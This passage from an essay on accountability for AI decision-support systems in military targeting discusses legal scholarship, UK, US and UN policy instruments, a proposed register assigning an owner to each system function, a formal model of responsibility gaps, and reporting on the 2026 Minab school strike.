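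Heller reasons similarly about command responsibility. In the Naser Orić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not identify the individual perpetrators if they show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. Civilian superiors can be liable too, which could include executives who control a contractor's programmers. Heller therefore finds only one narrow gap in command responsibility specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when someone is guilty of a war crime involving the weapon, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

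Heller's remaining question is whether machines will make unpunishable mistakes more often than people do. He thinks they may eventually make fewer, and he cites extensive research on human error. In one experiment, trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They did not account for the reliability of their sources, and they recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as novices.

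Heller also cites research that raises a problem for decision support. According to this research, neither expertise nor warnings cure people of automation bias, which grows stronger as the machine becomes more reliable. Heller uses these findings to argue against insisting on human control of autonomous weapons, but they also apply to an AI-DSS, which keeps the human in place. If the analyst honestly believes a wrong score, she has made the kind of mistake that Heller says is not a crime. By his reasoning, a court could not convict her of Christo's death, though it might convict an engineer who knew about the fault in the translation software and kept quiet.

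Heller's comparison covers only criminal liability, so the analyst and her service are still answerable in other ways for an honest mistake. He also takes the accountability objection to be mainly about consequences, namely that soldiers are more likely to commit war crimes if nobody punishes them. Sparrow's objection was about respect, and pointing out that human soldiers also kill without anyone taking responsibility does not answer it.

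### Bo's reply

Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees with Heller that many mistakes in war already go unpunished, but she denies that this has to continue. One cause is the law, which mainly criminalises intended harm. Governments also lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and many people believe that some mistakes are inevitable.

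Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on her. The commander believes that he acted on good information and stayed within the permitted number of deaths. Both can blame the intelligence. If the force then calls the deaths a "mistake", it may avoid asking what was wrong with how it works.

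Her other objection is to the comparison between human and machine error. There are no adequate statistics on human errors in targeting, so there is no benchmark for the machine. States have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unacceptable, and test results show little about how a system will perform on a different battlefield. Above all, human and machine errors no longer occur separately. People label the data a system learns from and choose the signs by which it recognises a fighter, such as regularly changing phone numbers. The system's output then influences the people who review it. An Israeli source told +972 Magazine that he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender, just to make sure it was male. If that man was a civilian, it makes little sense to attribute the error to the human or the machine alone.

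Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that bias and inadequate testing affect soldiers as well. An army cannot train them for every situation or make them realistically fear death in an exercise. He finds Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel concerning, but he considers whether decision support helps or hampers its users an empirical question. If software helps soldiers identify targets more accurately, the danger may be that they distrust it without good reason. He argues that the state must prove that an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers in the particular combat situation. He does not address Bo's argument about accountability.

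Heller is right that a comparison is still possible. Researchers could compare whole teams, some with an AI-DSS and some without, and count the civilians each team wrongly attacks. But someone would have to investigate both groups' strikes and record the mistakes, and an armed force that regards mistakes as unavoidable is unlikely to do this thoroughly. Without such a count, the state cannot meet the burden Heller places on it.

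Heller and Bo are also partly answering different questions. Heller asks whether the accountability gap is a reason to ban machines in particular, and Bo's reply does not show that it is. Bo asks whether states may leave the gap as it is. Heller's argument does not show that they may, and he could consistently support stricter rules for negligent soldiers and programmers alike.

### Whether the law has a gap

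In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United Kingdom stated that "there is no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomy in weapons. IHL, or international humanitarian law, governs how wars are fought. In the British view, it does not depend on particular technologies and already regulates how states develop and buy weapons. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool for British defence project teams, quotes the statement.

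American statements put more emphasis on people. US policy, as quoted by the website Rethinking SLIC, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". The Pentagon official who spoke to CNN in 2026 said that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI tools lawfully.

Some lawyers think AI strains the law more than such statements suggest. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* points out that the rules assume a human who distinguishes civilians from combatants, weighs the expected harm and cancels the attack if circumstances change. That assumption fails when a machine makes these judgements. This problem matters less for decision support, where a human still approves the target.

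But the critics can be right even if the British statement is true, because the law can apply in full without anyone answering for a wrongful strike. The law applies to the strike on Christo, since it forbids attacks on civilians and requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. To convict an individual, though, prosecutors need a crime, a suspect with the required state of mind, evidence, a court with jurisdiction and a government willing to let the case proceed. If the analyst honestly believed the score, prosecutors cannot prove the required state of mind, at least in her case. The state may still owe reparation, but somebody has to establish what its forces did. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Bo quotes, writes that the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap".

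The British training tool explains personal responsibility with an analogy from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* A handler answers for the harm a dog does, even if it "goes rogue". Someone who looks after a neighbour's dog is accountable if it attacks the postman, but the neighbour shares responsibility if he failed to mention that the dog dislikes postmen. By the same reasoning, a supplier that conceals a weakness in its translation software shares responsibility with the army that uses it.

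This view of who *ought* to be held accountable is plausible, and it fits well with Simpson and Müller's argument about risk. But it is a poor guide to who would be guilty of a war crime, because an officer who did not know about the software's weakness may have a complete defence, whereas the dog-sitter is accountable even if she knew little about the dog.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. This is too sweeping, because it does not account for the deaths that Simpson and Müller think can occur when everyone has done what they should. But it is persuasive for much of what went wrong in Christo's case, where people chose the three-minute limit and drew up the translators' roster. Institutions could make such choices differently if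 someone were clearly in charge of each one. One question in the British tool is how project teams ensure that every aspect of a system has "a clearly defined risk and accountability owner".

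## The case for assigning every function to a named person

The British question about a "risk and accountability owner" suggests a reply that accepts much of what the critics say. Software may produce an output that nobody chose or foresaw, but people decided whether to buy the software, how to test it, which errors to tolerate and how long an analyst would have to check its work. Supporters of this reply argue that if an armed force lists these decisions in advance and makes one person answerable for each, an inquiry into a wrongful strike will always have somebody to question.

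Matthias looked for a person who controlled what a learning machine did at a particular moment, whereas supporters of this reply look for the people who controlled the conditions it operated in. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the lift in his example would strand an executive on the 34th floor, but somebody let it keep learning after installation, and somebody left out a rule against half-hour waits. Such people are easier to find for an AI-DSS if the armed force freezes a version of the software, tests it and chooses when to replace it.

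### Responsibility across a system's life

Diplomats took up this idea in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". Under another, armed forces should operate such weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

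The principles' words about machines rule out only the machine itself as the responsible party, and Sparrow had already ruled it out. The reference to the life cycle is more useful for the allocation reply, because it covers people who made their decisions long before a strike. But the principles do not list those decisions or specify who should make them.

A research group at the standards body of the IEEE, an international engineering association, tried to supply some of this detail in *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in Defense Applications* (2024). The framework lists decisions that people have to make throughout a system's life. This is more practical than telling a commander that she "retains responsibility", a general principle that gives her little to act on. An engineer can use the list to see which decisions are hers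 and which she has assumed someone else is making.

Purchasing shows why the early decisions matter. In a briefing, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the phase in which officials specify how people will interact with a system, conduct legal reviews and check its quality. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the briefing among the events at the group's March 2026 session. Suppose a ministry buys the software in the Airwars story without requiring the supplier to record which version produced each score. The analyst who later confirms Christo's seven out of ten cannot repair that omission, however careful she is, and neither can the commander. Only the people who wrote and signed the contract could have prevented it.

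Supporters can therefore argue that the approach is fairer as well as more thorough. An inquiry that looks only at the moment of approval will tend to blame the analyst, who had the least time and the least say over how the system worked. An inquiry that covers the whole lifecycle can also consider who set the conditions the analyst worked under. The approach also gives people a motive to act before anything goes wrong. An official who knows she will have to explain a three-minute limit is more likely to find out what analysts can check in that time.

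### What governments have promised

Several governments have adopted language like this, but they differ over how much of the lifecycle it covers and who exactly must answer.

In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI "throughout all stages of the life cycle". The resolution covers military AI in general, so it includes decision support. However, it is a recommendation, and affirming that the law applies at every stage does not establish who is in charge of each one. A ministry could comply with the whole resolution and still have nobody responsible for keeping target data current.

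The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They accept that military use of AI needs to be accountable, including by keeping it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". They say that senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, and that defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources, methods and documentation behind it. These commitments also cover decision support. An auditor who could examine the tests of the translation software would be much better placed than one who had only the analyst's report. But the declaration has no legal force, and one senior official overseeing a large programme may know little about any particular test.

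British policy comes closer to allocating responsibility. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted the principle that "human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established", along with the means of human control throughout their lifecycles. JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns this and other principles into instructions for the ministry and the armed forces. It covers AI across defence, including decision support, and provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers in defence organisations. The directive is binding policy within the ministry, but not a statute. A senior officer who answers for an organisation's use of AI can make sure that others do their jobs but can't take personal charge of every threshold, roster and update.

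The main American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is more specific about who must approve what. Its 2023 edition requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the undersecretary for research and engineering for the first and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. Anyone investigating such a weapon would know which offices had approved it.

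The directive, however, is about weapon systems. It covers software that finds targets or draws an operator's attention to them as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a separate platform such as Maven, which passes targets to people who then choose a weapon, is at best a borderline case. The closest thing to an allocation for Maven is Feinberg's order of March 2026, which divided responsibility for the platform among three offices. But these offices are large organisations, and the "administration and oversight" given to the Pentagon's AI office could include dozens of the functions that matter in a strike.

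### The elements agreed in 2026

The UN expert group then took on a more ambitious task, spending thirty days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible international instrument. A November 2024 version included obligations throughout a weapon's lifecycle and a duty for states to ensure human responsibility and accountability, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) would also have barred states from manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. That provision would have put a duty on buyers and manufacturers as well as on the people who use the weapons.

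States disagreed about whether any of this was necessary. In March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said some wanted new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps" in existing law, which places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, ThePrint reported. Russia continued to argue that the law was sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

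The accountability part of the March draft repeated the idea that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this but insisted that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later explained a change in the wording about command and control by noting that the personnel who control a system may not be the same people as those in the wider chain of command. A list that assigns functions by following the chain of command from general to lieutenant could therefore omit the technician who changes the system's settings.

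By the summer, the draft also required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported the provision as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Assigning every function to a named person can also hardly close the accountability gap without traceability. A ministry can name the person who approved a software update, but that person has little to explain if nobody can tell whether the update affected a particular strike.

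The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of September 4 to 5. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair said the agreed elements included a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at various stages of the lifecycle, and "measures related to responsibility and accountability". But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

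These accounts are compatible, since a text can call for measures at various stages without mentioning design. The omissions still weaken the text as a basis for assigning responsibility. Engineers choose the training data and often the default threshold during design and development, and without traceability investigators will struggle to connect those choices to a death. The group kept the principle that people must be held accountable but removed much of what would help an inquiry identify them. The chair's summary does not mention a duty to name an owner for each function.

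Most decision support also falls outside the elements, because they concern autonomous weapons. Hours before the group adopted the text, the chair recorded how states should understand the definition of these weapons, in another session that the United Nations transcribed automatically. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It treats a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, differently if the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified that group themselves. It still covers a system that receives only a general category of target and determines which objects belong to that category.

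A capability test does not measure how much control people exercise over a system. The definition would seem to cover the Patriot, which has an auto-fire mode, even on a day when its crew approves every shot. A platform that ranks people and sends a list to an officer would seem to fall outside it because the platform cannot fire anything, even if the officer approves every name in seconds. Blanchard and Bruun would call such a platform a "de facto" autonomous weapon. A government could therefore avoid the elements by keeping a person in the process who adds almost nothing to it.

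The elements also do not bind anyone, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not think they created new legal obligations, and that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This position is fairly common among states with arms industries, and it shows where an owner in one country might have difficulty getting information about software made in another.

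The treaty's members considered the elements at their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. A majority wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This forum is therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule on these weapons before late 2028, and a rule modelled on the 2026 elements would still leave out most AI-DSS.

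| Instrument | Legal force | Covers AI-DSS? | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN guiding principles (2019) | Not binding | No, autonomous weapons only | A human chain of command and control |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Yes | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Specified offices approve most autonomous weapons |
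| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Recommendation | Yes | No particular person or office |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Binds the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Senior officers in defence organisations |
| Feinberg's Maven order (2026) | Binds the Pentagon | Yes, one system | Three offices with broad tasks |
| UN elements (2026) | Not binding | Mostly not | Humans, under general accountability measures |

The instruments that apply most widely are the vaguest about who is accountable. The more specific ones are internal orders, which the ministry that issued them can rewrite or withdraw.

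### The requirement, stated exactly

A no-gap allocation requirement would ask for more than any of these provisions. An armed force satisfies it only if, at every moment in the system's life, every function has one owner who meets six conditions:

1. **Authority.** She can carry out the function or order others to do so, and she can restrict or stop the use of the system if they fail.
2. **Competence.** She knows enough to recognise whether they are performing the function properly.
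3. **Information.** She receives the data, test results and complaints that bear on it, including those held by contractors.
4. **Time.** Her other duties leave her enough time to do the work.
5. **Acceptance.** She has agreed to take on the duty and knows what it includes.
6. **Record.** A register gives her name and post, a description of the function, and the dates on which she took it over and gave it up.

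Someone must also own each handover, whether one owner is replacing another or one function depends on the results of another. That person must confirm that the recipient has what she needs.

Each condition rules out a familiar way of naming someone on a form without making anyone answerable. Suppose the register lists a major as owner of the three-minute limit, but only a general can change it. If analysts tell the major that they can't read the evidence in three minutes, she can only forward the complaint. Because she lacks the authority to change the limit, the requirement is that the general should be the owner. If the general has the authority but never hears about the complaints, the information condition fails, and replacing the general won't help.

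Accepting a function can mean that a soldier has read a description of it, had an opportunity to point out what she lacks, and received an answer, even though she can't normally refuse a lawful duty. If an officer taking over the testing of translation software writes "I have no one who speaks this dialect", she passes the problem to whoever can supply a speaker and leaves proof that this person knew about it.

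The register needs both a name and a post for each function. Military staff change jobs often and inquiries can begin years later, by which time "head of target intelligence" may refer to three different people. The post matters because the function has to continue when its owner is asleep, on leave or dead, and her deputy must know that it has passed to him.

Each function should also have only one owner. Project managers follow a similar rule in a responsibility assignment matrix, often called a RACI chart, which distinguishes the people who do a task from the one person accountable for it. The owner can delegate nearly all of the work to others, but she remains answerable for choosing people who can do it and for checking that they have. If two officers jointly own the testing of the translation software, each can assume that the other has checked the regional dialect, which is the kind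 of problem the register is meant to solve.

One person may own several functions, but the requirement that every function have an owner must also limit which functions can be combined. For example, the officer who approves strikes should not also own the investigation of those strikes, and a supplier should not be the only judge of whether its update works.

The person who owns a function is answerable for it, but is not automatically to blame for whatever goes wrong. Assigning the function to one person also does not relieve anyone else of existing legal duties. An analyst who knowingly confirms a civilian as a fighter cannot defend herself by saying that another officer owns the scoring system.

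Handovers are easy to neglect because each side can do its own job properly. For example, a supplier might test its translation model on standard speech and accurately report that it passed. If the army's test team believes the supplier tested every language variety the army will encounter, it can reasonably turn to other work. But no one has tested the local dialect. The owner of this handover would have to ask what the test covered, compare that with where the army plans to use the software, and either arrange further tests or tell commanders about the limitation.

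### A matrix for the strike on Christo

The following matrix uses hypothetical posts and functions to show how an allocation might look in the Airwars case. A real register would add the holder's name and dates to every row and would probably be much longer, since these eleven functions are meant only to illustrate the method, not to prove that a list can be complete.

| Function | Owner | Evidence kept | Failure covered |
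|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping target data current | Head of target intelligence | Source and date of each entry; overdue checks | A site has changed use since analysts listed it |
| Testing translation on local dialects | Army test director | Speech samples; error rates for each dialect | Software wrongly produces "launching soon" |
| Setting the score threshold | Senior intelligence officer | Expected false alarms at each score; reasons for the choice | Too many civilians count as fighters |
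| Setting the time for review | Chief of operations | Time spent on each target; requests for more | Analysts confirm scores without reading the evidence |
| Rostering translators | Intelligence shift manager | Rosters; absences; unanswered calls | Nobody can check the machine's translation |
| Approving software updates | Army release manager | Version numbers; results of repeat tests | An update changes scores without users noticing |
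| Checking how the settings work together | System safety lead | Trials of the whole process at operational speed | Settings that are sensible alone are dangerous together |
| Approving the strike | Strike commander | Contents of the screen; legal advice; reasons | The attack goes ahead on inadequate evidence |
| Preserving the records | Records officer outside the strike team | Protected logs; a list of everyone who opened them | An inquiry cannot reconstruct the decision |
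| Assessing the damage | Assessment chief outside the strike team | Images; casualty reports; later corrections | A report counts a dead civilian as a fighter |
| Investigating incidents | Investigator outside the chain of command | Findings; required changes; deadlines | The same error kills someone else |

Suppose the strike kills Christo and the crates turn out to contain flour. Each person can still give an excuse that directs the inquiry elsewhere, but under the matrix each excuse leads to a person who has to respond to it. If the analyst says she had only three minutes, the chief of operations must explain why. His records might show that analysts had asked for more time on 40 occasions, or that this was the first sign of trouble.

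The investigator asks the test director about the translation. She might produce a report showing that the software often failed on this dialect, and a warning she sent to the intelligence staff a month earlier. She has then accounted for her part, and the investigator turns to the person responsible for the handover, who should have made sure the warning reached the analysts. If the test director has no results for the dialect, she has to explain why she approved the software for use in that region. She may have a reason, such as an urgent order to put the software into service, but then the investigator also has to question whoever gave the order.

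The row on combined settings covers a problem that an investigator could easily miss by questioning the other owners separately. Suppose that at a threshold of seven, 50 of every 1,000 people whom the software classifies as fighters are civilians. In trials, analysts with twenty minutes and a translator catch 45 of these mistakes, leaving five, so the senior intelligence officer accepts a threshold of seven. Later, the chief of operations cuts the review to three minutes because the staff is falling behind. Translators also aren't always available at night. Analysts now catch only 20 mistakes and leave 30. The number of civilians wrongly confirmed as fighters has risen sixfold, although nobody has changed the threshold or the software.

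Each owner could defend their own decision, because the threshold was reasonable for the process in the trials and a shorter review might be reasonable if the software made fewer mistakes. The safety lead's job is to prevent such defences from ending the inquiry. She has to repeat the trial whenever someone changes the time limit, the staffing or the software, and she needs the authority to restore the longer review or suspend use of the scores until she has the results. Naming her in the register doesn't meet the requirement unless she has that authority.

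Most of the work in the matrix would not slow an armed force's operations, because staff can test dialects, choose thresholds and check updates beforehand, and they investigate afterwards. Only the review and approval of targets have to happen under the pressure of a particular strike. The main burdens are the staff needed to do this work and the restrictions that owners might impose after seeing the results. A safety lead who insists on twenty minutes of review will reduce the number of targets the force can approve in a day unless it finds more analysts. Supporters of allocation would say that someone should make this choice openly, whereas at present it may be the accidental result of several smaller choices.

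The contractors' part of the system is harder to arrange. In the matrix, an Army release manager owns the approval of updates written by a supplier, so a person inside the armed force remains answerable for accepting the software. But she can judge an update only if the contract entitles her to test results and a description of the changes, and a supplier may regard some of that as a trade secret. Under the information condition, she should then refuse the update or record that she approved it without knowing enough. Refusal would make the supplier bear the consequences of its secrecy, while the record would at least show the investigator who decided that the risk was acceptable.

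The matrix is meant mainly to answer one of the three versions of the critique, that responsibility is divided among too many people. The evidence it requires could also help prove what happened. It is not designed to refute Matthias and Sparrow, who would ask whether the safety lead could fairly answer for a death her trials gave her no reason to expect, even if her six conditions were met and the trials were complete.

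## Whether an allocation can cover every function

The matrix for the strike on Christo has eleven rows, but a real targeting system involves far more functions. If an armed force leaves one out, it will have nobody to question when that function fails. The allocation reply therefore depends on whether anyone can draw up a complete list, and on whether having a person answer for each function means that someone answers for the strike itself.

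The problem of many hands makes it difficult to hold any one person responsible. One person's contribution may be harmless by itself. An analyst who leaves a building's record unchanged for another year hurts nobody unless someone later uses the record to choose targets. Several people may each hold part of a warning without recognising it as a warning. Dividing responsibility equally among forty people doesn't help much, because nobody can give a useful account of one-fortieth of a decision.

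In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use mathematics to study when a group's decision procedure ensures that at least one individual is responsible for whatever the group decides. They distinguish this from Matthias's problem, which arises because a machine cannot be responsible. The gap they study can arise even if every participant is a competent adult.

### When a procedure leaves no gap

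Naumov and Tao treat a decision procedure as a branching tree. At each point the participants act, and their combined actions determine the next point, until the procedure ends in Yes or No. For any participant *a*, the set win<sub>a</sub>(Yes) contains the points from which *a* can guarantee a Yes whatever the others do. One builds the set backwards from the endings. Every Yes ending belongs to it, and so does any earlier point at which *a* has an action that can lead only to points already in the set. The set win<sub>a</sub>(No) is built in the same way from the No endings.

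Their definition of responsibility follows a principle they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Someone is individually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the route to it, she could have guaranteed the opposite. She is responsible for a Yes if the route to it passed through a point in her win<sub>a</sub>(No). A procedure is *gap-free* if every possible ending has at least one person responsible for it.

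A *dictator* at some point in a procedure is a person who could guarantee either a Yes or a No from there. The procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every route through it passes a point at which someone is a dictator. Different people can hold this power on different routes, and nobody has to hold it for long. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a university dean can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee. She is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the question either way before handing it over.

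Their main theorem is that under perfect information, where all participants know everything that has happened so far, a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator on each route could always have guaranteed the opposite of what happened. The converse, that every gap-free procedure is an elected dictatorship, is harder to prove. In a gap-free procedure, every route must contain a point at which somebody can guarantee an outcome, or nobody would be responsible at the end of it. Suppose that at the first such point on a route, one person, Anna, can guarantee a No but not a Yes. She can then act so that a No stays guaranteed. Because she can't guarantee a Yes, the others may act so that she never gains the power to do so, and the procedure ends in No. Nobody else could have guaranteed a Yes along the way, since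 two people can't guarantee opposite outcomes at the same moment. Nobody could have done so earlier, because Anna's point was the first at which anyone could guarantee an outcome. So no one is responsible for this No, and the procedure has a gap, which contradicts the assumption that it has none. Anna must therefore be able to guarantee a Yes as well, which makes her a dictator.

The theorem implies that an armed force could keep a register naming a separate person for each of a hundred functions and still carry out a strike for which no individual is responsible in this sense, if nobody on the register ever had the power to decide whether it happened.

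The theorem holds only if there are two possible outcomes. Naumov and Tao give an example with a third, "Maybe", in which one participant can prevent any particular outcome but nobody can guarantee one, so the procedure is gap-free without a dictator. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a targeting staff that can strike a site, drop it from the list or keep it under observation.

### Voting on a target, or vetoing it

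Suppose three reviewers vote on a target by secret ballot, and the force strikes if at least two approve. No reviewer can guarantee or prevent a strike, because the other two can outvote her. If all three approve a strike that kills civilians, none of them is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition.

The same is true if the vote is two to one. Either member of the majority could have saved the civilians by voting differently, but only because of how the others happened to vote, and the definition requires a course of action that works however they vote. Under a looser definition, both members of a two-to-one majority would be responsible, but none of the three members of a unanimous panel would be, since no one of them could have changed the result alone.

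Voting openly and in turn helps only in some cases. If the first two reviewers disagree, the third decides alone and is responsible for the result. If they agree, the result is settled before the third votes, but neither of them could have guaranteed the opposite result, because the first had two colleagues still to vote and the second could at most have passed the decision to the third. Nobody is therefore responsible in four of the eight possible combinations of votes. A commander could close this gap as the dean does, by having the power to decide the matter herself before sending it to the panel.

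Armed forces more often send a target through a series of reviewers, any of whom can stop the strike. Suppose an analyst, then a lawyer, then a commander reviews the target, and the force strikes only if all three approve. If the strike happens, each of them is responsible for it, because any one of them could have prevented it. Adding more reviewers makes more people responsible without reducing anyone's responsibility.

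The veto chain has a gap only for strikes that don't happen. If the lawyer wrongly blocks an attack, she is not responsible for the attack not happening, because the commander might have blocked it anyway. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch. If the president decides not to retaliate against a nuclear attack, nobody is responsible for the lack of retaliation, because the president could not have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys. Someone worried about wrongful strikes can probably accept this kind of gap.

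The no-gap allocation requirement creates something close to a veto chain, because its first condition is that each owner can restrict or stop the use of the system. In Christo's case, the test director could have withheld the translation software, and the safety lead could have suspended the scores. If either power would have been enough to prevent the strike, its holder is responsible under the definition, along with the commander who approved the strike. On paper, the allocation makes several people responsible for a strike that otherwise had nobody responsible for it.

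But under this definition, everyone who could have stopped the strike is responsible, with no ranking among them. It doesn't distinguish the test director who ignored a failed test from the commander who had no reason to doubt the report. A reviewer who knows that four colleagues can also stop a strike may look less carefully, and each of the four may reason the same way. All five would then be responsible for a target that none of them had properly examined.

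### When nobody knows the decisive fact

The discussion so far has assumed that every reviewer knows everything relevant to the decision. Naumov and Tao use drawing straws as an example of imperfect information. Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob can't tell them apart. Bob could ensure the outcome he wants by pulling the right straw, so under the original definition he is responsible if he pulls the wrong one. But it would be unreasonable to blame him for that.

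They therefore also require knowledge. A person is *epistemically responsible* for an outcome if, at some point before it occurred, she could have guaranteed that it would not occur and knew how. Roughly, she needs an action that would work in every situation she cannot tell apart from the actual one. Bob has no such action, since pulling the left straw wins in one arrangement and loses in the other.

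This means gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. Having a person on every route who knows how to guarantee either outcome is still sufficient to prevent a gap, but it isn't necessary. Every gap-free procedure must have, on each route, someone who knows how to guarantee one outcome and has the power to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how to use it. A procedure that meets this condition can still have a gap. Suppose Bob may also withdraw and let Alice have the seat. He now knows how to lose on purpose, and one of the straws would win him the seat, although he doesn't know which. If he pulls the wrong straw, there is still nobody responsible for his losing.

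Whether someone in a veto chain meets the knowledge requirement depends on how one describes the outcome. If the possible outcomes are "strike" and "no strike", ignorance excuses no one, because even a reviewer who has no idea that a building is a school knows that rejecting the target will stop the attack. But she knows this about every target, including lawful ones, so she is responsible for a well-founded strike in the same sense as for a disastrous one.

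Holding her responsible for the *mistake* requires defining the outcomes as "right decision" and "wrong decision". Suppose it is right to strike a military base and to spare a school, and wrong to do the reverse. A reviewer who can't tell whether a building is a base or a school is then in Bob's position, because approving the strike is right only if the building is a base, and rejecting it is right only if the building is a school. If all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken record, they can approve a strike on a school without anyone being epistemically responsible for the error, even though any of them could have stopped the strike.

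Adding more vetoes to the chain won't fix this, because ten people reading the same false record are no better informed than three. Someone outside the chain may know the truth, but if she can neither stop the strike nor alert someone who can, she isn't responsible for it either.

Unlike Bob, reviewers can often look before they choose. Suppose that the last person in the chain can order a fresh and reliable check of the site. She then knows how to guarantee the right decision, which is to order the check and strike only if the building is a base rather than a school. If she approves the target without checking and it is a school, she is epistemically responsible for the mistake. Her ignorance excuses her only if checking was impossible, too slow or unreliable, or if nothing suggested that the record might be wrong. The last excuse lies outside the formal model, which assumes that she knows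 all her options.

### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. After months of work to identify the victims, Airwars named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

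The public account of how this happened comes largely from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The Pentagon has its own investigation, but officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some details below may be wrong, and the anonymous officials may have had reasons to emphasise other people's failures.

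The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that by 2018 commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The American record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

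At least one American analyst noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated that database, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, Aydogan (2026) summarizes CNN's reporting and credits a surveillance tool, rather than an analyst, with detecting the changes. In both accounts, the information existed but didn't reach the people choosing targets.

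The United States reportedly used "outdated" intelligence, but even its old imagery might have shown, on close inspection, that the building was no longer part of the base. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls separating the building from the base had stood for at least two years. The description in the database was probably older than the imagery, since CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the war's first targets went back more than ten years.

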